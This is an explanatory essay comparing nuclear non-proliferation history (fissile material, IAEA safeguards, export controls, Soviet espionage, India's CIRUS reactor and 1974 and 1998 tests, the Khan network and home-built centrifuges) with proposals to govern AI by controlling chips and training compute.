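# Nuclear proliferation and the control of AI compute: what India, North Korea and other cases show

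## What must a state acquire to build a nuclear weapon or train a frontier AI model?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. The United States built the first atomic bombs in 1945, and nine states now have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists them as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Since the 1950s, governments have tried to keep the number small through a treaty, international inspections and trade restrictions. Several of the nine, including India and North Korea, got nuclear weapons anyway, and some of their advances surprised foreign intelligence services.

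The most capable AI models, known as frontier models, are trained in data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best of these chips to China, and some researchers want to go further and set international limits on who may train very large models and how. Both supporters and critics of such limits cite the nuclear record. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear weapons policy at the funder Longview Philanthropy, argues in the magazine Asterisk that regulators should look for a technology's choke point, which he takes to be highly enriched uranium and plutonium for the bomb and "most likely computational resources" for AI. How far this comparison holds depends partly on what a bomb and a frontier model each require.

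### Fissile material and the two routes to it

In a nuclear explosion, atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms in a chain reaction. Only a few materials can keep this reaction going fast enough to explode. Every type of nuclear weapon needs one of the two in common use, plutonium or highly enriched uranium. General knowledge of how a bomb works became public fairly early, but these materials have been much harder to get. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes producing them as the most difficult step in building a weapon.

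Both routes start from natural uranium, a mix of isotopes, which are variants of an element that differ slightly in weight. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. A state that chooses enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium in gaseous form to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier. According to an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, most power reactors run on uranium enriched to at most 5%, the IAEA counts uranium as directly usable in weapons from 20%, though some researchers would set that threshold lower, and weapon designers usually want more than 90%.

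The other route is to make plutonium in a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant then separates chemically from the used fuel. Weapon designers prefer a particular mix of plutonium isotopes, but the plutonium in ordinary power-reactor fuel is also usable.

Both routes also have civilian uses, which causes most of the difficulty in controlling them. Any state that runs a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capacity to make weapon material. Wood and colleagues estimate that a centrifuge plant large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could instead produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. They also point out that a centrifuge plant uses little electricity and looks like any other industrial building, whereas a reactor is hard to hide.

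How much material is enough? The IAEA works with a planning figure that it calls a significant quantity, and the 2022 edition of the IAEA *Safeguards Glossary* defines it as roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. The values are:

- 8 kg of plutonium
- 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium, which comes to about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment

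These figures allow for losses in manufacture. They are often mistaken for the minimum a bomb requires, an error Moore (2025) sets out to correct in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that number, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. Moore regards the agency as chronically short of money, and so thinks any revision is as much a political matter as a technical one. The significant quantity therefore depends on how much inspection governments will pay for as well as on physics.

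A quantity of 8 kg is tiny compared with the world's stocks. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the independent experts of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, puts the total at the start of 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of the uranium but only a minority of the plutonium is in weapons or available for them. Estimates published by Kristensen and Korda put Russia's plutonium for weapons at about 88 tonnes, give or take 8. That 8-tonne margin of error equals a thousand significant quantities of 8 kg each. Accounting to within a few kilograms is feasible only where a state has opened its records from the start, which the older nuclear powers never did.

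### The treaty, the inspectors and the export licence

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, but keep the right to civil nuclear energy. A member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so its prohibitions did not bind them.

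The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks the promises and also promotes civil nuclear technology. Its system of accounting and inspection is called safeguards. The IAEA's brochure on safeguards likens the core of the work to auditing a bank. An inspector compares a facility's records with the state's reports, then confirms that the material is physically there. Inspectors rely on cameras and seals between visits. They also wipe surfaces for dust, because traces of plutonium or highly enriched uranium can reveal undeclared work.

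Each state's safeguards agreement determines what inspectors may examine. Treaty members without nuclear weapons must put all their nuclear material under safeguards, while the three states outside the treaty have accepted safeguards only on particular items. The five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily place some or all of their civil facilities under safeguards. According to the IAEA, 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force by mid-2025. Many have also accepted an additional protocol, a 1997 text that gives inspectors wider access to information and places.

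None of this physically stops a state from making a bomb. Wood and colleagues write that safeguards are meant to deter states through timely detection. Inspectors have to raise the alarm early enough for governments to act, and governments then have to act.

Export licensing works earlier, at the point of sale. A company that wants to ship a reactor part or a centrifuge component abroad has to apply to its own government for permission. In Britain, the Export Control Joint Unit's *Exporting items on the ‘Trigger List’* sets out what happens next. Before a licence for equipment designed for nuclear use can go through, the government of the receiving country must itself give four assurances:

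- nobody will use the item in a nuclear weapon
- the country protects its nuclear material against theft
- the material is under a safeguards agreement, with a backup to that agreement
- nobody will re-export the item, or what it produces, without British consent

Exporters should allow four months for this, and a few cases take more than a year. Plenty of useful equipment, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers, also has ordinary industrial uses. For these dual-use goods, officials instead judge the risk, considering factors such as whether the item suits the stated purpose and whether the buyer has a history of covert purchasing. Each government decides for itself, although the 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group follow common guidelines. Export controls seem to place only a light burden on trade in general. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) cites European Union figures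 for 2022 showing that export controls of every kind, nuclear and otherwise, covered 2% of the Union's exports and led to the refusal of 0.04%.

### Training compute

A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which are useless at the start of training. The developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's performance. The total number of calculations in training is called the training compute. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

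Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute, all of which require skilled people. They argue for regulating compute because the hardware is a physical object that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and supply with power, so a government can count it and withhold it from a buyer. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to control because they are information, which people can copy and send anywhere.

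The hardware consists of AI chips, high-end processors that perform many simple calculations at once. Most descend from graphics processors, which AI researchers began using in earnest around 2010 to 2012. For a large training run, the developer connects thousands of chips into a cluster that works as a single machine, normally inside one data centre, a building that supplies electricity and cooling.

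How much training compute a cluster delivers follows from simple multiplication:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time**

A chip's peak speed is the most calculations per second it can do in theory. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the developer gets in practice, and it is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

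Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022 and now a common reference point, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format usually used for training. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. It would therefore take 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

Other combinations of chips, time and utilisation can produce the same total. With 10,000 chips, the run would take about 290 days if utilisation stayed the same. With all 100,000 chips but a utilisation of 25%, it would take 46 days. Someone who knows only how many chips a building contains can therefore work out how fast its owner could reach a given total, but not whether the owner has done so.

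An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither threshold marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous, and there is as yet no agreed equivalent for compute of the "significant quantity" defined for nuclear material. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute, and Sastry and colleagues concede that some specialised systems have done impressive things with far less compute than frontier models use.

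### Who makes the chips

Very few companies can produce the hardware, and they depend on one another. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, does most of that work, making the most advanced processors for Nvidia and most of its rivals. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor to keep it supplied with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this memory.

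Rival chip designers mostly depend on the same suppliers. Google and AMD, for example, have their own AI chips, but they too rely on TSMC and so, indirectly, on ASML. China is the important exception. Huawei designs AI chips there, and the manufacturer SMIC has made them without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch government does not allow ASML to sell to China. Outside China, every company in the chain is based in the United States or in a place with close security ties to it, so a few governments acting together can cut a buyer off at several points. Sastry and colleagues add that the supply chain is highly inelastic, meaning that output cannot rise quickly when demand does.

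### What “controlling compute” can mean

"Controlling compute" can refer to quite different measures. The simplest is to deny chips to certain buyers, as the American export restrictions do. Like nuclear export licensing, this control applies at the point of sale, and the seller's government needs to know who the buyer is and whether the chips will stay with that buyer. It does not limit what approved buyers do with the chips.

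Tracking, by contrast, lets a state or company own as many chips as it likes, provided that monitors know where they are. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips and a requirement that developers and cloud providers (companies that rent out computing capacity) report large amounts of training compute. The nearest nuclear counterpart to tracking is the inspector's audit.

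Or governments might limit what people run on the chips, wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. A rule could forbid training runs above some number of FLOP, or permit them only on conditions. Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to enforce such a rule, including physical limits on how many chips an operator can link together and a mechanism that prevents a risky run from starting until several parties agree to it. They offer these as illustrations, disagree among themselves about which would be desirable, and say that some of the ideas still need fundamental research. Limits on use also require the most information, since monitors have to learn something about what a declared cluster is computing. Robichaud acknowledges in Asterisk that it is hard to tell from the outside whether computing resources are being used for good or bad ends.

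## How did states get around controls on nuclear supplies?

Supply controls, such as export licences and the classification of research, deny a state the materials, equipment or knowledge it needs for a weapon. The Soviet Union got around them by stealing bomb designs, India by using a reactor it had received for peaceful research, and Pakistan by buying centrifuge parts through a covert network. More than a dozen countries developed their own centrifuges without foreign help.

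### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

In the 1940s the United States and Britain tried to protect their lead by keeping secret the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and by seeking control of the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. The Soviet Union had only poor ore, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on the main histories of the Soviet programme. Enriching enough uranium from it for the simplest kind of bomb would have been slow and expensive. The ore was good enough for making plutonium, but a plutonium bomb is much harder to design. Soviet spies supplied the design, which made the Western hold on uranium much less important.

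The two most important spies were Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who were both physicists and communists. Fuchs had fled Nazi Germany for Britain. Hall was nineteen when he offered to help a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. Soviet intelligence received the bomb design from two separate spies, which reassured the leaders of the Soviet project that the design was not an American trick. Those leaders had reason to expect execution if the first test failed. In all, spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material, although fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees were Soviet agents.

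Some of the help came from published information. Within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project that left out the most sensitive details. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve and filled some of the gaps with stolen documents.

The FBI and army intelligence shared the job of catching spies, but they were hostile to each other. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, also worried about hiding its enormous budget from Congress. Investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, when they decrypted Soviet intelligence cables and matched an agent's cover names to what they knew of Fuchs's movements. He confessed in early 1950. The cables incriminated Hall too, but he admitted nothing, and the American government let him go because it did not want to reveal that it could read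 Soviet messages.

By the time Fuchs confessed, the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb, a copy of the American one, on 29 August 1949. The historian David Holloway reports that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without espionage by 1951 or 1952, two to three years later. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that espionage saved any time, because Soviet scientists put so much work into checking what the spies sent, but he accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. The essay leans towards Holloway's view, since checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, but treats the two to three years as an informed guess.

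Saving even a little time may have mattered. In 1948 Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he expected Soviet nuclear weapons to deter the Americans. Holloway also stresses that Soviet scientists could use the stolen documents because their own work was already so advanced. A state with weaker physics and engineering would probably have gained less from the same 10,000 pages.

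### India's Canadian research reactor

During the 1950s the American government moved from guarding nuclear technology to sharing it for civilian use, and other suppliers did the same. Canada provided India with a research reactor as development aid under a 1956 agreement, *CIRUS Reactor*. Canada paid the external costs of designing, making and installing it and trained Indian staff, while India provided the site, local labour and materials. The United States promised heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. India assured both suppliers that it would use their goods only for peaceful purposes.

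The IAEA did not yet exist, and the Canadian agreement contained only minimal safeguards. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the agreement gave India wide scope to extract plutonium for explosives from the reactor's used fuel. The reactor, later called CIRUS, started up in 1960. In 1964 India opened a reprocessing plant on the same site, at Trombay near Bombay.

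The argument that followed was about the word "peaceful". Engineers in several countries hoped at the time to use nuclear explosions for excavation, and Indian officials held that such an explosion fell within their promise. Schneider recalled in the cable *Indian Nuclear Explosion* that the State Department told India in writing in 1970 that the United States disagreed. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning after India stopped releasing figures on its plutonium production. Schneider also cited a 1972 opinion from Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. Both suppliers therefore knew how India interpreted the agreements and that the checks on the reactor were weak.

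On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, using plutonium from CIRUS. The test surprised the United States, although American intelligence had been studying India's programme since at least 1958. In 1965 analysts had even suggested that India might describe an underground test as peaceful, according to documents collected in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006). The Americans had strategic warning, because they knew India was gaining the capability, but no tactical warning that a particular test was about to happen.

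American agencies had come close to foreseeing India's 1974 test two years earlier. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) includes a series of credible reports from late 1971 and early 1972 that a test was imminent. In January 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that India might well succeed in hiding its preparations, because American agencies were giving the subject only modest priority. In June a Japanese diplomat told the Americans that India had decided to test and named the right desert, but they discounted this as one official's opinion. An interagency estimate in August put the chance of an Indian decision to test at about even. According to the official post-mortem later, the estimate's own findings justified odds of 60 to 40 in favour.

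American intelligence reporting on India's nuclear plans fell off during the twenty months before the test, and each agency assumed that another was looking for hard evidence. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger were busy with Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union and had little interest in non-proliferation. India kept its preparations secret, but the United States had also made little effort to detect them. India's nuclear tests in 1998 surprised the United States again.

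### The suppliers respond

A month after the test, Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards on the heavy water had been "lousy". The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) also describes gaps in the wider rules. The NPT required safeguards on exported nuclear material and equipment but did not mention technology, such as know-how for an enrichment or reprocessing plant. France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty, so other suppliers could expect French companies to undercut them if they insisted on strict conditions.

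Kissinger chose to work through a small, secret group of leading suppliers, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its founding members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. French diplomats feared that their country would seem to be joining a cartel of nuclear haves, and France joined only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus. In the autumn of 1975, the members agreed to show restraint in selling sensitive technology, to consult one another on difficult cases and to demand IAEA safeguards on a list of items.

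The guidelines were voluntary, and some members had other priorities. When Canada punished India for the test by cutting off reactor fuel and equipment, the Soviet Union supplied India instead. The group stopped meeting in 1978 and resumed only after the Gulf War had revealed the extent of Iraq's secret programme. Its members then agreed to supply only buyers that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, but years later they exempted India.

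Even so, the route India had taken seems to have become harder. Twelve years after the test, Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) still described India as the only country to have exploded a bomb made from imports for peaceful use. A government that sells a whole reactor can set conditions before it delivers, and after 1974 the main suppliers agreed on which conditions to set. They had much less control over a buyer who ordered parts one by one under false pretences, or over a state that made its own. George Vest, an American official who helped found the suppliers' group, wrote at the time that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not prevent "indigenous" development.

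### A. Q. Khan's network

India's test spurred on Pakistan's own weapons programme, which Zulfikar Ali Bhutto's government had decided on in 1972. According to Wood and colleagues, the test also prompted Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands for the European enrichment company Urenco, to copy centrifuge blueprints. Khan also took information about the companies that supplied the parts. Back in Pakistan, he used his European contacts to equip an enrichment plant, which made the uranium for the country's first bomb.

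Engineers from Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Britain and Canada helped Pakistan buy supplies for its nuclear programme. Other governments noticed early, and the United States pressed other supplier states to block shipments of particular dual-use goods to Pakistan. This delayed the programme but did not end it.

Khan later sold the technology to Libya, Iran, North Korea and possibly China, and offered it to Iraq and Syria. American and British intelligence were watching him. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya on board. Libya was already in secret talks with London and Washington. In December it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and its centrifuge parts were soon shipped to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to the Belfer Center's *Nonproliferation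 Strategy in the Centrifuge Age*. Khan confessed in 2004 to dealings with North Korea, Libya and Iran, and Pakistan put him under house arrest, according to the Sierra Club's *Dangerous Liaisons*.

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former State Department adviser, thinks people exaggerate the importance of Khan's network. In a chapter for *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), edited by Henry Sokolski, Kemp points out that Pakistan, Iran and Libya all had centrifuge programmes before they received outside help. The drawings Khan stole were incomplete, and the machine they showed was advanced and difficult to make. Pakistan's engineers had to compromise so much that their version performed worse than the simple machines other countries had designed for themselves. Kemp concludes that the theft probably slowed Pakistan down, and that Khan's customers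 then inherited the same troublesome design. He makes an exception for Iraq and South Africa, which got sound and timely help from experienced German engineers.

*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation from the same debate, takes the opposite view, that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea turned to illicit foreign suppliers because they could not make centrifuges themselves. Kemp's account of Pakistan rests partly on statements from the programme's former head and its chief scientist, who knew the work from the inside but also had some reason to play down what they owed to stolen drawings. That so many programmes looked abroad for suppliers suggests their managers thought home development would be slower or less certain. They may have been wrong, as Kemp believes, but we cannot know how Pakistan's programme would have gone without Khan.

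### Centrifuges built at home

Most countries' centrifuge programs started from a simple Soviet design. Austrian and German scientists whom the Soviet army had captured during the Second World War worked on it with Soviet colleagues, and by 1953 it ran well. The prisoners went home in 1956 knowing how it worked. In 1958 the United States hired one of them, Gernot Zippe, to build the machine again, and by 1960 the American government had published his reports.

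The United States regretted almost at once that it had let reports on centrifuges circulate unclassified. In 1960 it sent delegations to every centrifuge research group in the West to ask them to classify their work, and all of them agreed. But the earlier reports were already in circulation, and within a decade nine countries had successful centrifuge programmes. According to the National Security Archive, staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission had recognised in 1960 that classification could limit only the spread of the latest advances.

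Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) is the best-known study of how states got around controls on nuclear supplies. Kemp traced the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and examined what a basic machine requires, drawing on once-secret studies by the American and British governments. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, as he told MIT News in *3 Questions*. Seventeen of the twenty countries began with small, simple machines, and fourteen developed these without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapon material.

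The teams that developed centrifuges were small. The American and British programmes that began in 1960 never had more than fifteen technical staff each, and both had a design ready for mass production in about fifteen months. Their engineers had modest educations and almost no experience with centrifuges. Australia had the smallest team, which started with three people and never exceeded six. Its programme was the slowest independent one on record, taking almost six years. The average for all programmes with known dates was 25 months, with a typical spread of 11 months either way. Producing centrifuges in quantity took more people but less skill, and the British hired milkmen to make parts for their first pilot plant.

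A finished centrifuge plant is also small. Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), compares it with the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, which used an older method of enrichment. Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered forty-four acres under one roof and by 1945 consumed nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Kemp writes that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. That figure covers only the enrichment plant, and a state would still have to obtain uranium and turn the enriched product into a weapon.

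Such a building is also hard to find because it lacks the heat and radioactive traces that reveal a reactor. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957. Despite an intense effort against the Soviet weapons programme, American intelligence routinely judged that there were no such plants, until Russia told the United States about them some 34 years later. In the 1970s a human source reported that China had made weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges. American analysts could not confirm the report and continued to say there was no credible evidence, although China's programme had begun in 1961.

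### Do supply controls still bind?

Kemp concludes that technology stopped being a real barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, and that governments should focus on why states want nuclear weapons. The centrifuge is half a century old, and most countries have since become much better at manufacturing. He told MIT News that the hard part now is running a research and development programme. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed at that because of domestic politics and bureaucracy.

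One weakness in Kemp's argument is that his sample of twenty includes only countries that succeeded in acquiring centrifuges. It shows how little effort some states needed, but not how many others would fail if they tried. The sample also includes the United States, Britain, France, Japan and Sweden, which even in the 1960s had far more industry than a poor country has today. Kemp can answer that the early teams used only basic metalworking equipment, and that engineers now have better machine tools, computers and far more published information. This makes it likely that many developing countries could build a centrifuge, but it does not show that nearly all of them could, as is sometimes claimed.

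Kemp's critics also make a more modest case for controls, and Kemp, who does not want to abolish them, accepts much of it. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he considers controls useful for restricting high-performance centrifuges and for blocking routes to a bomb that do not use centrifuges. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, broadly agrees with him in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, describing controls as a hurdle that forces a state to develop the technology itself and spend time solving the problems that arise. Robichaud argues in Asterisk that the measures taken after 1974 raised the expense, time and risk of building a bomb. Pakistan and Iran are the clearest examples of delay, since governments that knew of their purchases were able to interfere, but this did not reverse either country's program.

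Controls can also help expose a programme. A state that cannot buy openly has to deal with smugglers, and intelligence services watch smugglers. Kemp's own evidence supports this. Iran, a customer of Khan's, had its programme discovered within about six years of starting, far sooner than the Soviet Union or China, which had no such dealings. A German engineer in the Khan network led investigators to South Africa's secret programme. But Libya's programme went undetected for roughly sixteen years, and even afterwards American intelligence knew a lot about what Libya had bought but very little about how Libya was using it.

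Kemp infers from these cases that if governments close the black market, the next state may stay with its own simple design and give them nothing to intercept. Broader "catch-all" export controls let officials stop the sale of any ordinary item that might help a weapons programme, but officials have to suspect the buyer first. Kemp's argument here is strong. Export controls are useful against states that need to import, or believe they do, but they do little against a competent state willing to work slowly and alone.

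Few states have tested the controls. Since India's explosion, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its stock. Jenkins counts nine members of the NPT known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work. Most of the countries in Kemp's study, including Italy and Sweden, stopped at enrichment, which he attributes to their economic and security ties with the United States and to the norm against nuclear weapons. Robichaud also credits much of this restraint to alliances and norms, but he thinks that the controls and the threat of sanctions or force reinforced them by making it harder and riskier to seek weapons. Both accounts fit the small number of nuclear-armed states, because alliances, norms and controls were all in place during the same decades.

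## Why did the United States miss India's nuclear tests in 1998?

India's nuclear tests surprised the United States in 1974 and again in 1998. On 11 May 1998 India set off three nuclear devices at Pokhran, the desert site it had used in 1974, and on 13 May it announced two more. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, describes the first morning in *The Lost Half Century* (Brookings, 2004), the opening chapter of his memoir. The head of the State Department's intelligence bureau heard the news from her deputy, who had heard it from CNN. Talbott telephoned the deputy director of central intelligence for details but had to break the news to him. The secretary of state and the national security adviser also learned of the tests from CNN.

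American satellites had been photographing Pokhran for years. In late 1995 their images showed India preparing for a nuclear test there, and the US government protested.

### The protest of December 1995

*Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) reports that the results of India's 1974 test were too poor to base a weapon on, and that the country's nuclear scientists kept asking for another test. Indira Gandhi agreed in 1982 or 1983 but changed her mind within twenty-four hours. Fair found no evidence that the United States knew about this.

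In November 1995, under Prime Minister Narasimha Rao, India resumed preparations for a nuclear test, and this time satellites photographed them. Declassified messages from that winter, edited by William Burr (2013) for the National Security Archive, show how hard the pictures were to read. In one message, they were described as "clear as mud". Analysts were following cables that would carry measurements from the test shaft. One day a thick cable seemed to have become two thinner ones, and the analysts could not tell whether the Indians had changed it or the satellite had photographed it from a new angle.

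On 10 December the State Department decided to protest. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed Rao's principal secretary, A. N. Varma, a satellite photograph of the site and warned him that a test would backfire. According to an extract from a biography of Rao on Scroll.in, Varma asked to keep the photographs for the scientists, but Wisner refused. The New York Times broke the story on 15 December, President Clinton telephoned Rao, and India did not test.

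Sources disagree about whether the protest was why India abandoned the test. DNA's *India aborted nuclear bomb plans in 1994* reports that Krishnan Santhanam, the scientist in charge of the test, told Indian television that the plans were put on hold because of apparent American pressure, though it places the episode a year earlier. The biography says the test was already scheduled for 19 December. But the journalist Shekhar Gupta argues in ThePrint's *Pokhran anniversary* that Rao had decided against testing well before Washington became alarmed. Gupta writes that Rao had asked for studies of the consequences and expected harsh sanctions and rising prices just before an election. That January, Steven Ghitelman (1996), an analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare a test without authorising one. Burr thinks this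 is what happened.

Gupta admits he guessed at parts of his account, and Santhanam may not have known what Rao was thinking. But the two accounts differ less than they seem to. American law already required sanctions on a country that tested, so the United States was putting pressure on Rao even if Wisner's visit made no difference.

### From one near-test to the next

Atal Bihari Vajpayee, of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), became prime minister in May 1996 and almost at once told the scientists to go ahead with nuclear tests. His government fell within two weeks, before they could carry them out. Fair reports that American intelligence noticed more activity at Pokhran but missed that the scientists had already placed at least one nuclear device in a shaft.

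That August Wisner called on Vajpayee, now in opposition, who asked him, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy told Washington that Vajpayee and his party would favour a test and that American arguments would not move them. Other officials were more hopeful. Specialists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory believed that politicians wanted a test but India's scientists did not, because the scientists knew their devices were inadequate and feared an embarrassing failure. Burr considers this view one of the causes of the later surprise. If Fair is right, nearly the opposite was true, and the scientists wanted to test because the 1974 results had been inadequate. In October 1997 they reportedly had devices ready again, but another prime minister, I. K. Gujral, turned them down.

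In its manifesto for the early 1998 election, the BJP committed to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", meaning to bring them into the armed forces. This was not quite a promise to test. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for the US Congress, notes that every major Indian party wanted to keep a nuclear option and that Vajpayee was considered a moderate within the BJP.

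Vajpayee returned to office on 19 March. He gave the scientists provisional approval and waited for a confidence vote on 28 March, which his coalition survived. Fair dates the final decision to 8 April, two days after Pakistan test-fired the Ghauri, a missile that Indian analysts believed could carry a nuclear warhead.

At the start of April, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, wrote to Clinton to raise the alarm about India's intentions. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, interviewed on ABC (1998), described the letter as notice that India was going to test. *India able to evade satellites*, Diamond's Associated Press report from the same day, says Sharif wrote only that India was pressing ahead with its nuclear policy. Either way, Pakistan had complained about Indian bombs so often that few in Washington were likely to take much notice.

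On 13 April, five days after the decision, CIA analysts finished a paper on the new government's problems and prospects. It barely mentioned nuclear weapons, and Richelson notes that the little it did say suggested no change of policy was imminent. The next day Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, met Indian leaders in New Delhi and urged restraint. Vajpayee told him about a planned review of national security and said there was no need to worry. L. K. Advani, the home minister, added that the BJP understood the difference between campaign rhetoric and the demands of governing. The planned review reassured American officials, because such a review could take years in India. After the tests, the State Department counted twenty high-level contacts in which Indians had said they had no immediate plans to test, and its spokesman accused India of "a campaign of duplicity".

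### What India hid

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, gave a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, ten days to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report is classified, but the government released a list of recommendations, and the CIA (1998) published a transcript of his 2 June news conference. He cautioned there that secrecy would distort the balance of what he could tell. In *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence*, Tenet (1998) admitted, "We did not get it right. Period," and accepted all the recommendations.

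When a reporter asked Jeremiah how far the surprise was an American failure and how far an Indian success at keeping a secret, he said "About equal." He confirmed that only a few senior Indians had known of the plan. There was some evidence that part of the leadership was unaware of it, so some of the Indians who reassured Washington may have believed what they were saying. India had also developed its programme by itself, which made it harder to recognise from experience of American, Russian or Chinese tests. Those preparing the test took care to avoid whatever they thought the Americans would look for.

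Later accounts give much more detail. According to *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021), crews worked at night and drove heavy machines back to their usual parking places by dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and desert plants. Scientists came to Pokhran in small groups under false names, wore army fatigues on the range, and called one of the shafts "White House". Clark's evidence is uneven. He takes the night work and the netting from a New York Times report published two weeks after the tests, and the code words from a 2018 web article on the true story behind a Hindi film about the tests. He cites nothing for the false names. Jeremiah's remarks are compatible with all of this but support only the outline.

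The claim that India staged a diversion is weaker still. Clark, citing an Indian Express article of 15 May 1998, says that India prepared to fire a small anti-aircraft missile at Chandipur, a range on the east coast more than a thousand miles from Pokhran. India brought in extra equipment to make the launch look like a test of the Agni, a ballistic missile that interested American intelligence much more, and the satellites supposedly concentrated on Chandipur. When a reporter asked Jeremiah, who had read the classified material, about the claim, he replied that he "wouldn't give too much credence to that report". Jeremiah was frank about other American mistakes, which makes it less likely that he was playing down a humiliating trick, and an Indian newspaper had reason to welcome a story that flattered India in the week of the tests.

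Another popular claim is that India chose a season of sandstorms for the tests to blind the satellites. Diamond reports that Tenet told lawmakers this in closed session, and the Indian Express had made the same claim the day after the first tests. Thomson (1998), in *India evaded sypsats?*, noted that checking it would require local weather records.

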